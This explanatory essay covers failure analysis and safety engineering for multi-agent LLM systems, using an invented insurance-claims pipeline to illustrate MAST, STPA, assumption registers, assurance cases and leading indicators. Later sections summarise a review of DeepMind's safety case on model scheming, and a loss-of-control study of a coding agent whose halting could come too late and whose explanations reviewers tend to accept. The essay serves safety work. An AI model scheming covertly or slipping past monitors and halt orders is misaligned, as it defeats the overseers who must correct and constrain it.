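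A sample of 150 is probably large enough to find the broad categories of failure but too small to find the rare failure modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 3,211 failed runs with 26 detailed labels. Fifty runs were enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the detailed labels. Finding 92% of the labels took 200 runs, and finding 99% took 2,000. One of the last labels to appear was an agent misreading a tool's output or evidence, which resembles the insurer's problem.

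At least one incident cannot have happened as Paul and Nandy describe it. They report that a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 between two programs, so an exact-equality test failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. Both programming languages use standard double-precision arithmetic, which stores those two numbers as the same value, so the test would have passed.

For the experiment, Paul and Nandy built a system of six components, including a search tool, a language model and an orchestrator. They designed one fault for each of the 23 modes and ran each fault 100 times with and without each candidate defence. Average recovery time fell 71%, from 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes with three or more defences. They call basic monitoring a naive baseline because many teams already retry failed requests at growing intervals.

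The injected faults also seem easier to deal with than real ones. Recovery took under half an hour even without the defences, while people needed days just to notice the silent failures in the incident reports. Paul and Nandy do not say when they start timing recovery. If they start when the fault occurs, faults in the test system were detected far sooner than they are in real systems. If they start at detection, the 71% leaves out the time before anyone notices, which is the longest part of a silent failure. They also wrote the list of modes, the faults and the defences themselves, and repeating one fault a hundred times is no substitute for testing a hundred different ones. The result is reasonable evidence that the defences can work together, but the insurer shouldn't expect the same percentage.

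### MAST and the search for the responsible step

The best-known classification of failures among agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It is based on traces, which are recordings of what agents wrote and did, rather than on incident reports. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. These fall into three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the task.

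The two classifications overlap less than their similar purpose suggests. A stale search index does not clearly fit any of MAST's three groups, and Paul and Nandy name no mode for an agent that ignores another agent's message. MAST also depends on the kind of system it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from agents with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Three of MAST's modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

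Finding out which failure modes matter requires counting them in successful runs as well as failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it is a useful warning sign. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Paul and Nandy's study covers only failures, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

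According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models would not remove all these failures, because agents, like people, also need to be well organised. The misread date only partly supports this. A better model might read the handwriting correctly, but it would not change which records the approver sees.

Newer work tries to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several such efforts. Who&When is a set of failure logs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. AgenTracer is a small model trained to identify both. Some of its training examples come from counterfactual replay, which means changing one step of a failed run and rerunning the rest. Most of these methods examine the trace without using a map of which agents communicate.

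Replaying the insurer's first claim shows the problem with blaming a single component for an error. If the extractor returns 4 June, Model B refuses the claim. If the extractor is unchanged but the reviewer finds 4 June, the payment also stops. A tool that identifies only the extractor as the cause therefore leaves the weak reviewer in place. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges may disagree about the cause even when given the same final answer and the same correct answer.

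### When a retry or an extra reviewer makes things worse

Retrying is a sensible response to a brief fault, but it can make a lasting one worse. Paul and Nandy report a system that kept retrying over a weekend because a tool had returned a malformed response, which cost 2,400 dollars. If three layers of software each make up to three attempts, one request can send 27 calls to a tool that is already failing. A retry can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If the payment tool sends 4,200 dollars and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt pays the customer twice, unless both attempts carry the same reference number and the bank rejects duplicates.

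Resubmitting rejected proposals to the same reviewer makes a wrong one more likely to pass. Suppose the reviewer rejects a certain wrong proposal nine times out of ten, with chance variation between runs, and the workflow allows up to five attempts. The chance that the proposal passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if the first rejection is final. Sending rejected proposals to a person instead avoids this increase.

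An additional reviewer can introduce errors if it can overwrite results. Suppose the extractor gets 980 dates right and 20 wrong. The reviewer corrects 12 of the wrong dates but changes 2% of the right ones, which is about 20. The pipeline now has about 28 wrong dates instead of 20. If the reviewer can only flag disagreements, those 20 dates stay correct, and staff spend some time checking the flags.

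Reviewers who see each other's answers can also discard a correct one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's views and a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, the later stages of a chain did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the chain ended with a confident probability. An insurer that adds a third reader should therefore record that reader's date before showing it the other two readers' dates.

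### Containing an error

This table lists four ways software engineers can limit how far a fault spreads. Paul and Nandy tested versions of the first three. The last column applies all four to the misread date.

| Measure | How it works | Result in the test system | Effect on the misread date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check | Tests a result before the next component receives it | Caught 73% of silent failures | Helps only if it looks for conflicting dates |
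| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after repeated failures and returns a fallback | Cut the components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4 on average | None, because the extractor reports no failure |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and quota | Cut affected requests from 78% to 28% | None, because the date travels in a normal message |
| Rate limit | Caps what a component may do in a given period | Not measured separately | Limits how many false payments go out |

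The circuit breaker in the test opened after five failures in 30 seconds. Paul and Nandy stress that it must check output quality as well as error codes, because most AI failures return a success code. Choosing which alarms should open it is a separate problem. The fallback must also be recognisable as a fallback. "Date unavailable, send to a person" is safe, whereas a default date would give Model B another false fact to accept.

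A rate limit caps the damage from bad payments, even though it cannot distinguish them from good ones. If the pipeline may make up to 20 payments an hour without approval, each of at most 5,000 dollars, it can lose no more than 100,000 dollars an hour through unapproved payments. The limit holds whatever the models do, as long as ordinary software enforces it.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants divide a system into fault containment regions, so that a fault in one does not spread to the others, and keep the parts that need the most assurance small and simple. When a component is too opaque to verify, engineers put a guard around it that checks each proposed action while the system runs and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. For example, an AI system may fly a drone while a conventional navigation system overrides it at the edge of the permitted airspace.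 Engineers can verify the navigation system because it does not use AI.

A guard that works correctly can still fail if its input is wrong. The insurer could write a simple, fully verified program that compares the date of damage with the start of the policy. But if the program gets the damage date from the extractor, it will compare the extractor's incorrect date of 12 June with the policy's start date of 10 June and let the payment through. Bloomfield and Rushby identify the same weakness in self-driving cars, where a safety check cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed.

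Changing the task sometimes makes a reliable guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle on its own track, so that it no longer has to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the insurer could send every claim that arrives within 30 days of a policy's start to a person. This rule needs only two dates from the insurer's own records, so no model has to read anything. It would have stopped the first payment if the customer had claimed in June. It would also delay honest customers whose pipes burst early, and it would not catch a forged report in the second year. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that guards can add failures and hazards of their own.

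For many tasks there is no such rule. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to specify a correct result when a language model does general office work, and that the checker may need to use AI too. They still think such a checker is useful as one of several layers. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in when the plant leaves its safe range, and a shutdown system. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the plant's safety does not depend on it. Similarly, a second AI reviewer could reduce the number of bad claims that reach the 30-day rule or the approval limit. Bloomfield and Rushby also call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two such layers.

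### When faults multiply

In a one-way pipeline, an error can spread no further than the last component. In a large fleet of agents, or a system with shared memory, it can keep circulating. The outcome then depends on the branching ratio, β, the average number of further faults that each fault directly causes.

If β, the average number of new faults that each fault directly causes, is below 1, the chain of faults dies out. The expected total, counting the original fault, is 1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β), which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.9. If β is above 1, a single fault can spread through much of the system. An insurer could estimate β by planting 100 wrong dates in an isolated copy of its system and counting the wrong records they directly cause. If it found 60, β would be about 0.6, and each wrong date would lead to about 2.5 wrong records in total, counting itself. If it then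 let the agents read one another's notes and the count rose to 110, β would be about 1.1, and errors would no longer reliably die out.

Nagaraj and Lee work out the size of an outbreak in a large fleet with random connections, where each connection passes on a fault with the same probability. When a fault spreads widely, the share of agents it reaches, *S*, satisfies:

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*)

The last term is the chance that none of an agent's connections to affected agents passes on the fault. With β = 2, a widespread fault reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into equal segments with no connections between them divides this share by the number of segments, to 40% with two segments and 10% with eight. The fault still reaches about 80% of the affected segment. Segmentation protects the rest of the fleet only when the fault starts in one segment, and a bad update to a model that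 every segment uses could affect all of them at once.

The segments also have to be separate on every route by which faults can spread. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical routes, such as shared tools and credentials, from messages that persuade another agent to take a harmful action. If each fault causes an average of 0.8 further faults through technical routes and 0.4 through messages, both numbers are below the threshold of 1, but together they come to 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the numbers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the larger number determines whether the outbreak spreads, and in this example it dies out.

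When messages alone have a ratio above 1, cutting the technical routes no longer limits the size of the outbreak, however many segments there are. These results come from idealised random networks with illustrative numbers, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting losses. If an insurer gives each region its own copy of the pipeline but lets every copy read and write one claims history, errors can still spread by the route that carried the false date to the approver.

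## Finding the assumptions on which safety rests

Splitting the claims pipeline into regional copies keeps an error within one region only if the copies share nothing. A designer who has forgotten that the copies use a common claims history will assume this is true, and will probably not write the assumption down because it seems obvious. One way to find such assumptions is to start from a harm and work backwards to the beliefs that would have to be false for it to happen.

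Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a step-by-step method for finding these assumptions. It uses a theory of accidents from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whose *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that engineers already use the method widely in aviation, rail and defence.

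### STPA on the claims pipeline

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. For the invented insurer, these include paying money it does not owe, leaving a valid claim unpaid, and sending private documents to the wrong customer. They then name the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as a payment order ready to go out for damage the policy does not cover. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the pipeline must not release a payment unless the policy was in force on the date of the damage. The analysts do not yet ask which component might be at fault.

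Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which records who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. The dependency map shows where a fault can travel, but the analysts need the control structure to see who could stop it.

| Controller | Commands | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Head of claims | Set the approval limit; suspend the pipeline | A monthly report of payments and known losses |
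| Approver | Approve or refuse a payment above 5,000 dollars | The current file and the stored claims history |
| Reviewer (Model A) | Release or reject Model B's proposal | The proposal and the customer's file |
| Payment tool | Send money | The bank's confirmation |

Drawing this table exposes two weaknesses. The approver never learns how payments below the limit turned out, so she cannot notice that many of them were wrong. The head of claims may hear about a wrong payment a month late, and only if somebody has found it.

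Every controller acts on a picture of what it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. She attributes many accidents in complex systems to a mismatch between the process model and reality. When the approver agreed to pay for the ruined floor, her process model included a stored date of 12 June that nobody had checked against the plumber's note.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here are the results for two of the commands:

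| How the command could be unsafe | Reviewer releases a payment | Head of claims suspends the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A customer with a valid claim cannot repair her boiler | Wrong payments continue after staff notice a pattern |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The damage happened before the policy began | The claims handlers cannot cover the work after a storm |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The release comes before the customer's last document | The month's payments have already gone out |
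| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Payments for temporary housing continue after the customer has moved home | The pipeline restarts before anyone has tested the repair |

Suspending the pipeline sounds like the safe choice, but the right-hand column shows that it can cause losses too.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, the insurer might release a payment for damage that happened before the policy began. In one scenario, the true date is on a handwritten page that Model A cannot read, so the reviewer has no sign that the date is in dispute. In another, the reviewer rejects the proposal, but its answer arrives late and the workflow software treats the delay as approval. In a third, the customer sends the plumber's report the day after the review, and nothing in the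 workflow reopens the file. In this third scenario, the insurer loses the money even though every component works as its designers intended.

### From a scenario to an assumption

Analysts turn a loss scenario into an assumption by asking what would have to be true for the scenario not to happen. The scenario with the handwritten page gives the assumption "Model A can read every page that shows when the damage happened," and the one with the late report gives "Customers send all their documents before the review."

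Some of these conditions can become requirements that the system enforces. For example, the insurer could program the workflow to reopen a file whenever a new document arrives. Safety would then no longer depend on customers sending everything at once. Conditions that the system cannot enforce stay on the list as assumptions.

A new safeguard often replaces one assumption with another. Suppose the insurer sets Model A to flag any page it cannot read, and sends flagged files to a person. The insurer no longer needs Model A to read all handwriting, but now needs it to detect when it can't. If Model A confidently reads "4 June" as "14 June", it will not flag the page.

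Leveson describes the same effect in TCAS, a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. An instruction to climb could distract a pilot during takeoff, so the designers added a mode that shows nearby traffic without giving instructions. This solution rests on the assumption that pilots will use the mode only during takeoff or when approaching parallel runways, so somebody has to check how they use it.

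### The contrast with failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, ask how each one could fail, and trace the effects. An engineer who examined Model A this way could list "returns the wrong date" as a failure and trace it to a wrong payment, so FMEA might have caught the insurer's original mistake. It is much less likely to reveal the problem of the plumber's report arriving a day late, because no component fails in that case.

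In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for this reason when they chose methods for analysing AI agents. Mylius also values STPA because it does not assume that something has broken. But neither study applied FMEA to the same system to see what it would miss, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the problems he reports. The case for STPA therefore rests more on how the two methods work than on a measured difference. An insurer could reasonably use FMEA for the known faults of each component and STPA for the way people and software control them.

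### Two applications to frontier AI

Mylius tested the method on a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI agent runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code, and software monitors and human auditors are meant to stop it. Mylius lists six possible losses and refers to 18 hazards, then works through four unsafe commands as examples.

The resulting scenarios include ordinary organisational problems. A security team might delay a shutdown because the company wants to finish an important project. A command might not take full effect, with no check in place to catch the failure. An auditor might be easier to mislead than the designers supposed. Each depends on a false belief, such as that closer monitoring is an adequate substitute for stopping the agent. The analysis made these beliefs explicit. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive,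 and a longer search found more.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory, which they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop an agent could be correct but come too late, because approval is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

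They also used two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis examines a description of how an organisation plans to govern a system. It produced about 50 findings, many of them about missing or unclear responsibilities. For example, the public documents describe a power to pause or restrict an agent, but not who holds it. They name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The laboratories may have settled these matters internally, so the gaps in the public record may not exist in practice.

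The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is used to identify how normal variations in everyday work can combine to create danger. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the same policies govern the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so all four can weaken together if managers relax those policies under pressure. They also point out that a human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and so tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The insurer's approver could do the same if Model B's reasons for paying appear at the top of every file.

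Neither study shows that STPA prevents accidents. Mylius analysed a published scenario, not a running system. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed the hazards in practice and that other analysts would draw the system differently. They also used language models to propose scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. They did not rank the results by importance.

The closest thing to evidence that the analysis prevents incidents is a Google pilot that Mylius cites. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects in it. Google judged that doing the analysis beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for so little work, but Google made the judgement in hindsight and had no comparison group.

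### Leveson's assumption-based method

STPA can produce a long list of assumptions, which an organisation then has to act on. Leveson's method for doing this borrows ideas and vocabulary from Assumption-Based Planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly to help the US Army with medium- and long-term plans. Planners who cannot forecast the distant future can still ask what their plan assumes and what they would do if an assumption stopped being true. Leveson applies this to engineering and uses STPA to find the assumptions.

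Assumptions deserve attention when their failure would lead to serious harm and could plausibly happen during the system's life. Leveson calls the second property vulnerability, and prefers it to an estimate of likelihood. Engineers often have little basis for such estimates when a technology is new, and they can dismiss a hazard because of a low estimate before anyone has studied its causes. For the Boeing 787's batteries, the assumed rate of dangerous events was one per 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

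Leveson's alternative has only two categories, possible and impossible, but likelihood still plays a part. She treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as implausible enough to ignore, although it is physically possible. She accepts that plausibility can be seen as a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that a rough yes-or-no judgement leaves less room for error than a precise figure. The insurer can use both approaches. It can judge plausibility to decide whether an assumption goes on the list and, where it has good data, use numbers to help decide how much to spend on it.

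Leveson then distinguishes several kinds of response. Suppose the insurer assumes that its approver reads the original documents before she decides. These are the options:

- Shaping actions keep the assumption true. The software could hide Model B's proposal until she has opened every document.
- Hedging actions prepare for its failure. The insurer could hold large payments for two days, so that it can still cancel one if somebody finds a mistake.
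- Signposts are foreseeable changes that call for a planned response. If the insurer expects to open in a new region next spring, it can decide now to hire a second approver before the number of files doubles.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned. A manager could check each month whether the approver is still opening the documents.

The 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why someone must be responsible for these checks. A ground controller and the collision-avoidance system TCAS could give pilots conflicting instructions, and the designers had decided that pilots should always follow TCAS. Safety rested on the assumptions that airlines trained pilots to do so and that two controllers were on duty in the control centre. According to Leveson, the centre had been operating with fewer than two controllers at night for some time. The airline involved had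 long failed to provide the training, and apparently nobody had, or exercised, responsibility for checking that it did.

Assumptions can also be tied to dates. The designers of TCAS planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles because they assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years. They recorded the assumption beside the requirement, so later engineers could find out which calculations to redo if traffic became denser.

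Leveson's categories can serve as a checklist when there are no more scenarios to work through. They cover the hazards and their causes, the effectiveness of controls, and how people will use the system. They also cover how the organisation developed the system, how well the organisation supervises it, and the judgements of severity and vulnerability. For example, the insurer may have rated late payments as a minor inconvenience without considering a family with no heating in January.

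### An assumption register for the insurer

The insurer can record the results in a register. This one has five assumptions:

| Assumption | Claim it supports | Reason to believe it | How it could fail | Owner | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A can read the pages that show when the damage happened | The pipeline does not pay for damage before the policy began | 98% accuracy on typed files | Customers send photographs of handwriting | Claims intake | Send files with handwriting to a person |
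| The reviewer catches the extractor's errors | Review stops most wrong proposals | It caught nine in ten planted errors in typed files | Both run on Model A | Claims assessment | Lower the approval limit until a different model does the reviewing |
| The vendor gives notice before it changes Model A | Past test results describe the current system | The contract requires notice | The vendor changes the model without renaming it | AI platform team | Suspend both instances and test them again |
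| The approver reads the original documents | A person stops large wrong payments | She did so during a trial in a quiet week | She relies on stored dates when she is busy | Payments | Hold large payments and bring in a second approver |
| The test copy cannot send real money | Tests cannot harm customers or the insurer | An engineer set it up that way | The test copy uses the live service account, which can also send payments | IT security | Stop the tests, block the account and check the bank records |

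The third column is often the most revealing. The first two assumptions rest on tests with typed files. An empty cell there would also be useful, because it would show that someone had believed a claim without a reason anyone could state.

The reason given for the fifth assumption shows only that the engineer intended to cut the test copy off from live payments, not that it is cut off. IT security should therefore confirm the isolation before every run and after every change, and should be able to stop a test immediately.

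Each owner has to know when to act, so Leveson wants every warning sign to come with the assumption it concerns, how and when somebody will check it, and what will happen if the assumption has failed. Choosing good measurements and alarm levels is a separate problem, but the insurer should agree on the response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring if the project's managers have conflicting goals.

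The 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal is an extreme example of what happens when nobody acts on warnings. The designers had assumed that refrigeration would keep a reactive chemical cool, but the plant was running with the refrigeration switched off and the threshold of the temperature alarm raised to match. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure the problems were fixed.

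### Assumptions and doubts in an assurance case

The register records which claim each assumption supports, and an assurance case sets out the full argument for that claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such arguments are harder to maintain for AI than for conventional machinery, because people discover some of a model's abilities only after training it and an outside vendor may update the model at any time.

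The writer of an assurance case can make an assumption explicit in a side claim, which justifies a step from evidence to conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes side claims as one of the building blocks of Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining assurance cases. For the insurer, the evidence might be that Model A returned the right date in 98% of test files, and the conclusion that it will do about as well on customers' files. That step needs the side claim that customers' files resemble the test files.

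*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If auditors find that the pipeline paid for a pipe that burst before the policy began, this rebuts the claim that it never pays for such damage. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If one customer file in 12 includes a handwritten page and the test files had none, Model A may still read customers' files well, but the test no longer gives the insurer a reason to think so.

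The insurer can answer this defeater by testing Model A on handwriting, or by narrowing the claim to typed files and sending the rest to a person. If it does neither, it should record a residual doubt, explain why it accepts the remaining risk, and name the person who accepted it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about conditions that affect safety but are outside the developer's control. Monitoring the system in operation is one way to manage such doubts.

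STPA can supply the structure of the argument. Mylius suggests a top claim that the system is safe to deploy, supported by claims that each loss will not happen. Claims about hazards, commands and loss scenarios sit below these, and evidence that the safeguards work sits at the bottom. If the insurer learns that customers send handwritten pages, it can follow the links up from that scenario to every claim that needs revision.

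### What DeepMind tested and what it might deploy

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, searched for defeaters in a published safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the required capabilities.

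The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the system that DeepMind's staff would use. They therefore mapped out a deployed system themselves, with 11 components, including memory, tools, access rules, monitors, and the people who set tasks and review results. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

The other components affect what information the language model has and what it can do. A model that seems to have little information about its surroundings in a short test may get more from its instructions, stored memory or search results. The safety case depends on the assumption that an ability missing from the language model will also be missing from the whole system. The insurer made a similar mistake when it tested Model B with correct facts and then connected it to an extractor that sometimes supplied false ones.

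Barrett and colleagues judged the tests to be moderately good evidence that the model lacked the abilities in the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak evidence for the stronger claim that it lacked them in deployment.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a faulty software release. Neither incident required stealth. However, the reviewers had set their own threshold for severe financial harm at one billion dollars, which only the CrowdStrike incident meets. DeepMind's vaguer definition, harm serious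 enough to "significantly harm humanity", might not cover either incident.

The review does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have had a system description that they never saw. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had published it only as research. They praised the company for setting out its argument openly enough for others to examine, and for listing some of the defeaters itself.

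### Assumptions that nobody has thought of

The assumptions that cause trouble are often ones nobody has thought of. STPA does not solve this problem, because its systematic questions cover only what the analysts have included in the control structure. The insurer's four controllers have seven commands between them, which leads to 28 questions about unsafe commands. None concerns a sudden change to Model A, because the control structure leaves out the vendor. The insurer's dependency map includes the vendor, which is a good reason to compare the map with the control structure.

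A structured search can still find more than experience alone. Leveson reports an experiment at a drinking water treatment plant in which Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs. They found 43, only six of which the staff already used. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The experiment does not show how many signs the search missed, or whether the plant had fewer accidents afterwards. Leveson acknowledges that her experience of documenting the assumptions behind TCAS is only anecdotal evidence that the work is feasible.

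The number of findings may also become a burden. An analysis of NASA's plans for supervising the Space Shuttle identified 250 potential risks. Leveson replies that before the programme lost the shuttle *Columbia*, it had been collecting 600 measurements every month, and none of them helped predict the accident. Most of the 250 risks needed a safeguard but not continual measurement.

Outside reviewers can identify assumptions that insiders no longer notice. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system in the DeepMind safety case was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of the case's writers. They also built counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Each of the six reviewers first read the safety case alone to avoid simply adopting the others' opinions. The whole review took about four person-months, but the reviewers found many of the main concerns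 in the first reading, and the more experienced reviewers found more of them. A shorter review by experienced people may therefore be worthwhile when there is no time for a full one.

Outsiders can share assumptions too. Bloomfield helped create the method the reviewers used, and two of the reviewers, Fillingham and Walpole, also worked on the loss-of-control study. Someone with a different kind of knowledge may help more than another safety specialist. The insurer could show its test files to a plumber, who might well ask why none of them is handwritten.

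Some protections work even if nobody has identified the assumption in advance. Leveson points out that engineers can often guard against a hazard without knowing all its causes. The insurer's cap on hourly payments is one such protection. If an unexpected accident does happen, Leveson advises the organisation to find out why the assumption behind it was not on the list, because others may be missing for the same reason.

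## Choosing and testing leading indicators

The insurer's assumption register names an owner and a response for each assumption, but the owner still needs a way to notice that an assumption is failing. A usable indicator has six parts. The signal is what the insurer measures, and the baseline is the signal's value when the insurer last had good reason to trust the assumption. The threshold is the value that triggers action, and the time window sets how much data goes into each reading. The last two parts are the required action and the owner, who must take it.

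### Three indicators for the claims pipeline

Suppose the insurer has fixed some of the weaknesses in its pipeline. Model D is now the reviewer and flags 60% of the wrong dates that Model A extracts. About one file in 12 in the test set now includes handwritten pages, the same proportion as in customers' files. The insurer wants to know whether these improvements last, and whether the approver is still doing her job.

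| | Reviewers disagree when they should | Approvers read what they approve | Customers' files resemble the tested ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Planted wrong dates that Model D flags | Planted discrepancies that the approver finds | Files with a handwritten page |
| Baseline | 60% | 90% | 8% |
| Threshold | 21 or fewer out of 50 | 7 or fewer out of 10 | 15 or more out of 100 |
| Time window | One week | One month | One week |
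| Owner | Claims assessment | Payments | Claims intake |
| Required action | Send every proposal to a person until the reviewer passes its tests again | Hold large payments and bring in a second approver | Send files with handwriting to a person and test the pipeline on a new sample |

Counting how often Model D disagrees with the extractor would be easier than planting errors, but the count could fall either because the extractor has improved or because Model D has started missing the extractor's mistakes. With planted errors, the insurer knows which dates are wrong. The workflow must remove the planted files before they reach the payment tool.

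The threshold of 21 is a compromise between catching a decline and avoiding false alarms. A reviewer that still catches 60% of wrong dates flags 30 out of 50 on average, and flags 21 or fewer in only 0.8% of weeks, or about one false alarm every two and a half years. If its true rate drops to 40%, the alarm will go off in 67% of weeks. A threshold of 25 would catch the same decline in 94% of weeks, but would cause a false alarm about every ten weeks.

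The insurer could check whether the approver reads the original documents by planting discrepancies that appear only there. This is better evidence than the time she spends on each file, which costs almost nothing to measure but includes any time she leaves the file open while she answers the phone. Ten planted files a month make a coarse indicator. An approver who finds 90% of discrepancies will trigger a false alarm in 7% of months, and one whose rate has fallen to 50% will trigger the alarm in 95% of months.

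A claims handler should sort the sample of 100 files by hand, even though Model A could do it more cheaply. Model A might classify handwriting it cannot read as a smudge, which would keep the count low when handwriting was causing trouble.

### Indicators of risk and of control

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in the safety argument still holds. One claim in the insurer's argument is that review catches 60% of wrong dates. If review now catches only 40% of the planted wrong dates, the argument has lost part of its support, even if nobody has yet found a false payment. An ordinary business measure, such as insurance claims settled per hour, could improve while review gets worse.

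*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) defines a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator as one for how well a safeguard works. The two belong in pairs, so if the risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one.

For the insurer, the share of files with handwriting is a risk indicator and the reviewer's catch rate is a control indicator. If handwriting doubles, roughly twice as many wrong dates will reach the reviewer. The number that get through will stay constant only if the reviewer misses 20% of them instead of 40%. The insurer could therefore require a catch rate of 80% whenever handwriting exceeds 16% of files, and send the handwritten files to a person if the reviewer falls short.

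Stelling and colleagues looked for such thresholds in twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, which explain how each company intends to manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A score of 10% means a framework barely acknowledges the criterion.

| What the framework should contain | Result among the twelve developers |
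|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for risk | Eight scored 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Reasons why each pair of thresholds keeps risk within limits | None scored above 50% |
| A schedule for repeating tests of capability | Seven scored 10% or below |
| Monitoring of outside changes, such as more capable attackers | Ten scored 10% or below |
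| The assumptions behind measures against loss of control | Ten scored 10% or below |

Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives someone who wants to cause harm, without defining how much is meaningful. OpenAI's framework has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if, for several months, progress equal to the step from the company's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a numerical threshold for safeguards, which is that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. None of the frameworks had a threshold of that kind.

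These scores are based on documents, not on what companies do internally. Developers also get credit for having a threshold, so one could score well with a threshold that is far too lenient. The scoring involved judgement, although several researchers reviewed it and published their reasons. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve developers, G42, write its framework. The assessment is also partly out of date, because it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but an outsider still cannot check whether a developer has crossed a threshold it never defined.

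### Measuring drift in behaviour

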